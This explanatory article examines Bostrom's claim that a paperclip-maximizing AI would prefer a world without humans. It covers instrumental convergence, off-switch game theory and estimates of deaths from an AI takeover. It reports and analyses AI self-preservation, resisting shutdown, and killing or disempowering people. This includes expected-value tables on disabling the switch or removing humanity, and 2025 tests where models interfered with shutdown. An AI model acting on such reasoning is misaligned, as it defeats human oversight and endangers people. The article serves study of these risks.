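# Nick Bostrom's remark that a paperclip-making AI would prefer a world without humans

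## The 2014 interview and the earlier versions of the thought experiment

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. Writers on the risks of AI use it to argue that a machine could wipe out humanity without malice, because its goal gives no weight to people. One of the most quoted short versions comes from an August 2014 interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said that such an AI would soon realize it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off.

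Bostrom was then a philosophy professor at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is about machines that surpass human intelligence and the problem of controlling them. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), it came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, so the interview fell between the two releases. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Bill Gates recommended it, according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016).

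### Terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom used nearly this definition in a 2003 conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. A corporation does not qualify either, because its parts are too loosely joined to make a single intellect.

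An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are the final goal, while wire, electricity and factories are instrumental. "Wanting" here requires no feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point to the podcast host Sam Harris in a conversation that MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). A system is already a paperclip maximizer if it repeatedly works out which policy leads to the most paperclips and then carries out that policy. Choosing the policy requires only answers to questions of fact.

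In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an intelligent system need not be wise or kind. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

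Yudkowsky defends the thesis with a story in which a being from another dimension offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People could work out how to make a great many while still growing food and doing research. He argues that an AI that pursued paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective. The story makes it plausible that competence at making paperclips does not depend on the motive. It gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such an AI, but Bostrom presents the thesis only as a claim about which agents are possible. Yudkowsky also has a reservation about the word "orthogonality". He told Harris that humans who become smarter may change what they value, though a paperclip maximizer would not.

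Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom discusses five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He credits two earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids that term because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He observes that few people have a drive to file a tax return, though most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

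### The interview

Kathleen Miles interviewed Bostrom for The WorldPost at the Huffington Post, which published the piece on 22 August 2014 as *Artificial Intelligence May Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Miles writes that Elon Musk sent a tweet "earlier this month", which fits that date because he sent it on 3 August. Noema, a magazine that Miles cofounded, now hosts the interview under the headline *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Bostrom's answer has the same wording in Noema's version as in a copy that a blogger posted in August 2014.

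Miles said Bostrom had written in the book that superintelligent AI could become dangerous because it would seek to improve itself and acquire resources, and she asked him to explain. He asked her to imagine an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. He said it would soon realize that things would go "better if there were no humans because humans might decide to switch it off", which would mean fewer paper clips. He added that human bodies hold "a lot of atoms" that the AI could turn into paper clips. It would therefore steer towards a future with many paper clips and no people.

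The switch-off reason is that humans might turn the AI off, and it would then make fewer paper clips. The atoms reason is that human bodies are made of matter that the AI could turn into paper clips. The two reasons are independent, and the atoms reason would apply even to people who could not reach a switch.

Miles had asked about self-improvement and resources, so the order of Bostrom's reasons is a little surprising. He began with self-preservation, which is on his list of convergent goals but was not in her question. His reason about atoms addressed resources, but he did not discuss self-improvement. When Miles went on to ask about an AI with a limited number of clips to make, he repeated the switch-off reason. He also told her that the analogy extends to any AI, and that the point is that the AI's actions "would pay no heed to human welfare".

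### The versions of 2003

Bostrom had first used the paperclip example eleven years earlier, in the 2003 paper, while arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He writes that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter that goal. He returns to paperclips when he discusses design mistakes. In his example, a well-meaning team gets the goal system wrong, and the resulting AI turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

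The AI in the paper resists a change of goal, and nobody tries to switch it off. Bostrom explains that an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X, turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, so it has reason to refuse.

The paper does mention killing, in a passage about the first superintelligence in general. Bostrom writes that such a system might be powerful enough to thwart any interference with its top goal. It could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently, or block their attempts to interfere. He gives no reason why it would choose killing over the alternatives. On his website, he describes the paper as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth."

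It is disputed whether Bostrom was the first to use the paperclip example. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky described the kind of hostile AI that worried him as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists. He used the phrase in passing and did not mention a factory or explain how the AI got its goal. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August.

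Yudkowsky therefore used the idea publicly more than four months before Bostrom. He told Harris in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message of his on the subject. A search of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, found nothing before March 2003. The case for Bostrom is that he published the first developed version and must have written it some time before the conference, possibly before March. He cites two works by Yudkowsky in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

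Later accounts differ on who created the thought experiment. Chen wrote in 2014 that Bostrom did, and LessWrong editors also credited him on an old wiki page, *Paperclip maximizer*. On the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* page, the revision history shows that an editor replaced a line about conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003 with a credit to Yudkowsky's post. The two men knew each other's work, and the surviving dates show only who first used the word in public, not who first thought of it.

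Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the thought experiment. In Bostrom's version, the designers specify the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's *squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which the designers aim at one goal but the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips. Researchers call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment. In the interview, Bostrom supposed an AI with the goal of making paperclips and didn't explain how it came to have that goal.

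### The 2012 paper and the book

*The Superintelligent Will* contains the first full version of the argument behind the switch-off reason. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent is still around later, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He adds that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of one particular body or program may matter little to it. Keeping its final goal intact is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

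Bostrom brought humans into the argument in the paper's conclusion. He wrote that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, count grains of sand or calculate the decimals of pi would have a reason, "in many situations", to gather physical resources without limit and, "if possible", to remove anything that might threaten it or its goals. In footnote 21, he added, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Although he was more certain about the resources, he mentioned the threat first when he spoke to Miles two years later.

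The same conclusion also makes the danger depend on the AI's circumstances. Bostrom writes that it might be possible to arrange matters so that the AI best pursues its goal by promoting human welfare. Its behaviour would take a "sinister turn" when it expected to get more decimals of pi by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate.

Bostrom reused much of this in *Superintelligence*. Chapter 7 has the paper's title and the same five headings for the convergent goals. In chapter 8 he repeats the sentence about eliminating potential threats "if possible" and moves the footnote about humans into the main text, keeping its "might" and "certainly". The paperclip AI also appears in chapter 8. It manages production in a factory, has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

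In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classes the paperclip example as "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the chapter's material on how AI could go wrong, explains the term as an AI diverting most resources to infrastructure, at human expense. The book's example is therefore closer to the reason that human bodies contain atoms the AI could use than to the reason that humans might switch it off.

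### What Bostrom left out in the interview

Bostrom gave Miles the conclusion without most of these conditions, and the most important one he left out was "if possible". In the book, the AI's power is a separate step in the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, lists as a premise that the AI is clever and powerful enough to take control of everything on earth it could use, people included. Miles had asked about superintelligent AI, so Bostrom could take that power for granted. But his answer says only "an AI", so a reader who sees it without her question can't tell that it refers to a superintelligent one.

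He also dropped the phrase "in many situations", and with it the possibility that cooperation might serve the AI better. He didn't mention other AIs either. In 2012 he had warned that a superintelligence unsure whether it had powerful rivals would face strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend", and that these might qualify his examples in important ways.

In the footnote, "might" applied to whether humans are a threat at all. In the interview, Bostrom says that humans *might* decide to switch the AI off, but that the AI *will* realize it would be better if there were no humans. He now expresses uncertainty only about what people will do, not about what the AI will conclude. He may not have changed his mind, since he was giving a journalist a short spoken answer and the fuller argument was already in print.

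He told the story again to Rudyard Griffiths, chair of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. Vice quotes the passage in an article that seems to date from 2015, since its writer places Musk's praise for the book "last fall". This time Bostrom explicitly makes the machine a superintelligence, perhaps one that people built to run their paper-clip factory. He says it would have "incentives, instrumental reasons, to harm humans", and adds, "Maybe it would want to get rid of humans", so that they do not switch it off. The "maybe" applies only to getting rid of people, not to the incentive to harm them. He again gives the atoms reason second. He ends by claiming that most goals one could give such a machine would be inconsistent with the survival and flourishing of human civilization, which is a broader claim than any in his answer to Miles about paper clips.

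## Why an AI with one goal would avoid being switched off

Bostrom's switch-off reason depends on an argument about means and ends. For the paperclip maximizer, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI has one final goal, and the goal is about the future: that there be as many paper clips as possible.
2. The AI can foresee what would happen if people switched it off.
3. If the AI is off, there will be fewer paper clips than if it stays on.
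4. Therefore the AI has an instrumental reason to stay on.

The argument also requires that the AI choose whichever action it expects to lead to the most paper clips. The AI doesn't need to fear death or hate anyone. It would stay on because it expects that to lead to more clips, which is also why it would buy wire, and it would switch itself off if it expected that to lead to more clips.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

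Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in "The Basic AI Drives", a paper he presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript of his talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own values. Omohundro applied the reasoning to any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

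In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the argument to friends. Some adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others objected that the argument applied only to evolved or emotional systems, though its premises don't involve evolution or emotion. Section 2.1 of Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the general form of the argument.

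In June 2016, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a robot with the sole directive of fetching coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He explained that the robot would try to survive because a dead machine can't achieve its purpose, not because the wish to survive is innate or put there by humans. The familiar wording, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", is on a workshop slide by Russell (2017). In his slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, he answers "Death isn't bad per se" to people who propose simply leaving out human goals such as self-preservation.

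### Testing the premises

An AI with one goal has a reason to stay on only until it achieves that goal. Russell's robot no longer needs power once it is certain that it has delivered the coffee, but the paperclip maximizer never finishes, because more clips are always better. Omohundro notes that "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, give no reason to stay on, but he considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

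It also matters that the AI has only one goal. An AI that cared about both paper clips and obeying its owners would have the same reason to stay on, but would have to weigh it against its reason to obey. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will come to maximize a single measure of value, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. But an AI with consistent preferences could still prefer to let people switch it off.

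The AI also needs foresight (premise 2). Deep Blue chose its moves by examining chess positions, which don't include information about its power switch, so it couldn't work out that staying on would help it win. Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence because he thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons it has.

Shutdown usually means fewer clips (premise 3), but not always. If the owners were switching the AI off to install one that makes clips faster, it would have a reason to let them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's general argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a single AI that counts paper clips, it is enough to say that an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of clips.

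Even if all three premises hold, they only give the AI a reason to stay on, and trying to prevent a shutdown may reduce the number of clips it can expect to make. Suppose the AI will make a million clips if it stays on and none if it is off, and it estimates a 1% chance that people will switch it off. If it does nothing, it expects to make 990,000 clips. Suppose it could also try to disable the switch, but people would certainly switch it off if the attempt failed. An attempt with a 95% chance of success gives an expected 950,000 clips, so the AI should leave the switch alone. Trying to disable it is better only if the chance of success is above 99%. A superintelligence might have such odds, but a weaker system with the same goal would have reason to cooperate.

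### Gallow's agents with random desires

Bostrom told Miles that the analogy extends to any AI, which is a claim about agents with many different goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined a precise version of that claim in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, for example, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

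Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A number, D(W), represents how well each possible world W would satisfy Sia's desires, and Gallow treats these numbers as random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and none carries any information about the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score. Gallow proves or argues for several results:

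- In a one-off choice, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. If the only options are staying on and allowing shutdown, the odds are even.
- When there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one with a predictable outcome, provided that the numbers follow a normal distribution. An act with an uncertain outcome averages over many worlds, so its score tends to be middling and is seldom the highest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances for three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
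- In a series of choices, Sia is more likely to do what leaves it more choices later. In many simple cases it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.

An example shows the bias towards later choices. Suppose Sia can take prize *a* today or wait and choose among *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. It will wait unless *a* is the best of the five, and if all five are equally uncertain, the chance of that is one in five.

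Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, even though this result might suggest one, since an agent that is off makes no more choices. His counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six risk of death and face the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, random desires make Sia much more likely to play at the first stage, because playing opens up more possible plans. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence.

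Gallow's results do not affect the argument about the paperclip maximizer, which has a definite goal that it serves better by staying on. They count against extending the argument to any AI, and even there much depends on how he samples the desires. Sia may care about any detail of a world, including which act it chose, and the value it places on each world is set independently. Hardly any of these desires resemble a goal that a person would give to a machine. The even odds also come from one-off choices, but the purpose of instrumental goals is to put an agent in a better position for later, which Sia has no chance to do in such choices. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, and he calls for empirical work on which desires future systems will have.

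### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

People might switch an AI off to change its goal, so the argument that it would avoid being switched off is closely tied to the argument that it would keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument uses only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal when the failure would occur.

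In the LessWrong discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic replied with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational if she doesn't press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she will never finish without pressing the button, so she is refusing a necessary means to her goal.

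Another commenter expressed the disagreement in formulas. An agent might maximize E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], which scores every future state sₜ by the goal the agent has now. Or it might maximize E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], which scores each state by whatever goal the agent has at that time. The second kind of agent would have an incentive to give itself a very easy goal.

A paperclip maximizer judges the future by its present goal, so it would refuse to replace that goal, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Southan says in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually useful and that he is not predicting what an AI would do. His objection therefore weakens a claim about what rationality requires of every agent, but it gives no reason to expect this AI to let anyone change its goal.

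### The Off-Switch Game

In 1951 Alan Turing raised the possibility of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have an incentive to allow this. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

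Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which:

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is worth +10 | Result if the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot benefits from waiting even when it is only slightly unsure. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. In general, the robot's gain from waiting is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the human chooses rationally. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm.

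A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide. If the human never makes a mistake, acting and waiting both give the robot 10. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in twenty, waiting gives only 9.5 on average, so the robot does better to bypass the human.

The paperclip maximizer has even less reason to wait, because it isn't trying to do what is best for people. Suppose it has a plan that would make 10,000 clips, and there is a 60% chance that people would allow it. Acting at once would make 10,000 clips, while waiting for permission would make 6,000 on average. People would decide based on what they want, so the AI couldn't learn from their decision which plan makes the most clips. To the AI, the off switch is a hazard like lightning, and possibly a worse one, since people would be most likely to stop plans that turned most of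 the world into clips.

Russell proposes building machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn about them from human choices. How well this works depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the worked example, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 4.6 if the human allows 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. It falls to −1 if the human decides by tossing a coin, and the robot would then do better to switch itself off.

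If the robot's belief about an action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the human allows the action with probability π(U), the robot's gain from waiting is σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C), where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The gain therefore rises when the robot is less certain and when the human's permission follows the action's value more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty isn't always enough.

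Uncertainty also has a drawback, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Present AI systems

Language models fit the premises only loosely. Developers train them to predict text and then to produce responses that score well with people or automated graders, and nobody writes a single final goal into them. But a model working as an agent on a long task may meet the premises during the task, which would make it more like Russell's coffee robot than the paperclip maximizer. It has an objective, it may be able to tell that a shutdown is coming, and the task will remain unfinished if it stops.

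Some models interfered with shutdown in tests in 2025, but researchers at Google DeepMind traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model that takes its instructions to mean it should finish the task first may be trying to obey rather than resisting shutdown against its users' wishes. In 2026, researchers at the AI evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research linked an incident involving an OpenAI agent to instrumental convergence.

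## Whether it follows that the AI would want no humans

An AI with a reason to stay on doesn't necessarily have a reason to get rid of people. Bostrom told Miles that it would be "much better if there were no humans", which ranks a world without people above a world with them. If people vanished without any loss to the AI, nobody could switch it off, and it could expect to make more clips. Whether it should try to remove them is a separate question. A farmer may wish there were no crows and still decide to protect the crops with a net instead of killing the birds. In his next answer, Bostrom went from preferring a world without people to acting to bring it about, saying that "you would want to eliminate humans because they could shut you off".

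According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that wants to be more certain of staying on may first end its dependence on humans, if it can, and then prevent them from disabling it. In the extreme case, it might kill everyone, which would guarantee that people pose no further threat. An AI too weak to disempower humanity might instead hide its goals or strike a deal that benefits both sides.

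### Expected clips

The same kind of calculation applies to removing people as to disabling the off switch. The AI again makes 1,000,000 clips if it stays on and none if it is off, but now there is a 5% chance that people will switch it off if it leaves them alone. It could try to remove humanity, but if it failed, people would switch it off before it made any clips. It could also let people live and cut the risk to 0.5% by protecting itself in some other way, perhaps by hiding copies of itself on other machines.

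| What the AI does | Chance that it stays on | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 95% | 950,000 |
| Tries to remove people, with a 90% chance of success | 90% | 900,000 |
| Tries to remove people, with a 99% chance of success | 99% | 990,000 |
| Lets people live but cuts the risk to 0.5% | 99.5% | 995,000 |

Trying to remove people is worthwhile for the AI only if the risk of the attempt failing is lower than the risk of people switching the AI off under its best alternative. Here, an attempt with a 99% chance of success is better than doing nothing but worse than hiding copies of the AI. The AI's best choice is therefore to let people live, even though it would still prefer a world without them.

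Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on three premises that he didn't mention to Miles: that removing humans would almost certainly work, that no gentler remedy would work as well, and that living people would be of little use to the AI.

Several writers doubt that an AI would rule out options less drastic than killing everyone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses game theory and evolutionary biology to argue that an AI with goals unlike ours would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to eradicate them. Its examples are systems in which each side has power over the other, so the argument weakens as the AI becomes more powerful than people. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.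 The paperclip maximizer gives people's welfare no weight, so only the resources and risks involved in killing them could deter it.

An AI that still needs human workers could lose a lot by getting rid of them. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. People run the power plants and replace broken parts. The specialized chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a long supply chain in which much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' minds. In the model, if losing human workers cut the AI's output by a tenth, an attempt with a 99% chance of getting rid of humans would produce 891,000 clips on average, fewer than if the AI left people alone. If output stopped altogether, the AI would prefer a world with humans even to one where the attempt succeeded.

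An AI might learn to do all this work itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI could be confident of its skills only after testing them, and that people would more easily notice an AI running its own chip factories than one lying about its goals. A commenter objected that the post doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions, but agreed that the AI would need a habitable earth for some time. The argument therefore gives the AI a reason to wait, but it wouldn't protect people once machines could do their work.

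### An AI too strong to switch off

The main objection to the switch-off reason is that an AI able to remove humanity may be too strong for humanity to switch off. Suppose an AI would make a million clips if it survived and none if it were switched off or failed in an attempt to remove people. If the attempt had a 99.9% chance of success, and people left alone had a one-in-100,000 chance of ever switching the AI off, it could expect 999,990 clips from leaving them alone and 999,000 from trying to remove them. The switch-off reason therefore doesn't favour killing when the AI is too weak to remove people, or so strong that they hardly threaten it. It favours killing only if the AI's chance of success grows faster than its safety from people, which may happen for some period in between.

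Some of Bostrom's remarks in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, can be used to support this objection. He said that shutting off a misbehaving machine, as some people propose, may be hard once people depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the Internet is. He also asked why chimpanzees hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

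The comparison with chimpanzees supports Bostrom's claim that people might fail to switch off a superintelligence. It also suggests that the superintelligence would have little need to kill people to stay switched on. Humans have never had to exterminate chimpanzees to stop them from shutting humanity down. Chimpanzees are endangered mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests, which is closer to Bostrom's other reason, that the AI could use the atoms in human bodies. Yet about a minute earlier in the talk, Bostrom said that "human beings in this model are threats", because they could prevent the AI from solving its mathematical problem.

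### The rival AI

A common reply to the objection is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, even if they could do nothing against the first themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* and says the second might be a real problem for the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they create next.

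The chance that humans will build a rival is a better reason to want them gone than the off switch, because that danger remains after the AI outgrows human control. The risk can also add up. If people had a 0.1% chance each year of building a rival that stopped the AI, the risk over a thousand years would be about 63%. An AI planning that far ahead might accept a 1% chance of failure to remove that risk.

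The AI needs only to stop people from building rivals, which it could do by destroying chip factories and watching what people do. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the AI could either permanently remove humanity's ability to create powerful competitors or become so strong that no later superintelligence could even inconvenience it. The supplement warns that the AI may be unable to become that strong if some attacks always take a lot of resources to defend against. It also points out that the AI doesn't control when a rival will appear, which might push a young AI into acting too early. At that point, the AI would still be weak enough to have something to fear from people.

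Much therefore depends on whether watching people is harder than killing them. Soares thinks it is, because clever people would try to subvert the monitoring. A commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If the commenter is right, the rival-AI argument gives the AI a reason to take power from people but only a weak reason to kill them.

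### The atoms in human bodies

The argument about human atoms concerns a tiny amount of matter. All human bodies together have a mass of about 5 × 10¹¹ kg, which is about one part in 12 trillion of the earth's mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg. An AI that made only steel clips could use even less of this matter, since an adult body contains only about four grams of iron.

An AI that wants as many clips as possible has reason to pursue even small gains. Soares argues that it would therefore use the energy in living things on earth as well as the sun's far larger supply, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it used to get it. By a calculation he recalls from years ago and hasn't checked, burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

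For the AI to gain by killing people for their atoms, the atoms must be worth more to it than the effort and risk involved. If attacking people carried even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruining the AI's plan for the planet, the expected loss would be about twelve times what their bodies are worth. So the atoms could be the deciding reason only for an AI that was already almost perfectly safe from people. Such an AI would prefer to kill them unless they had some use.

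The atoms that people need to live matter much more than the atoms in their bodies. An AI that turned the earth into clips would kill everyone on it even if it had no interest in their bodies. Soares adds that if it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the sun, the earth would freeze. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky writes that leaving a hole in the shell for the earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of $170 billion, and expects the AI to refuse, as Arnault would.

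### How many people would die

Paul Christiano, who pioneered methods of training AI from human feedback, answered Soares in the comments on his post. He thought that billions of deaths were about 50% likely if AI took over, and that Soares had badly explained why they weren't 1% likely. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping the earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh losses this small. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting nature or on respecting gods they don't believe in.

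Christiano thought people were more likely to die because AIs were fighting one another. Moving a few days faster gains AIs little as a group but may win a war for one of them. He also worried that weak AIs might kill people to carry out threats or to make a takeover secure.

Soares replied that he was explaining only why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. He acknowledged that a case for human extinction also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people at all, which he said he wasn't making there. He expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he gave less weight to long wars over resources. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what real AIs will want.

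Ryan Greenblatt also commented on the post, with a rough 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expected about half of all living people to die on average. By takeover he means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He gives separate estimates for three causes of death:

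| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| AIs expand industry and ruin the human habitat | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs actively want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Industrial expansion causes fewer deaths in these estimates than one might expect because Greenblatt thinks that AIs would probably care about people a little, or that others would pay them to keep people alive. He puts the chance of a small motive like this at about 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at about 20%. One reader replied that he couldn't put the chance that an AI would care even a little any higher than 10–15%.

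Greenblatt agrees with Bostrom that everyone would die if an AI had all the power and no motive to spare anyone. But he thinks they would probably die as a by-product of industry, a reason Bostrom didn't give to Miles.

John-Clark Levin argued in 2026 that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI in time or force it to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

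He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He also says that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. These figures are consistent if none of the 63% counts as a takeover and about half of humanity dies in the 8%, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about whether an AI could seize power and leave most people alive.

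Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. In his view, current AI systems that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people at great risk to itself, so working out which action would yield the most paperclips would be a poor way to predict its behaviour.

### An AI with a limited goal

Miles asked whether one could program the AI to make no more than 100 clips a day for ten days. Bostrom agreed, but said the AI would then maximize the probability of making exactly 100 clips in ten days. He then spoke of a total of 1,000, so the 100 was presumably a slip. He also changed the goal from a limit to an exact target. An AI that only had to stay within the limit could make no clips at all, and it would have no reason to avoid being switched off. If its goal were to make as many clips as the limit allowed,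 it would have a reason to stay on until it had made all 1,000.

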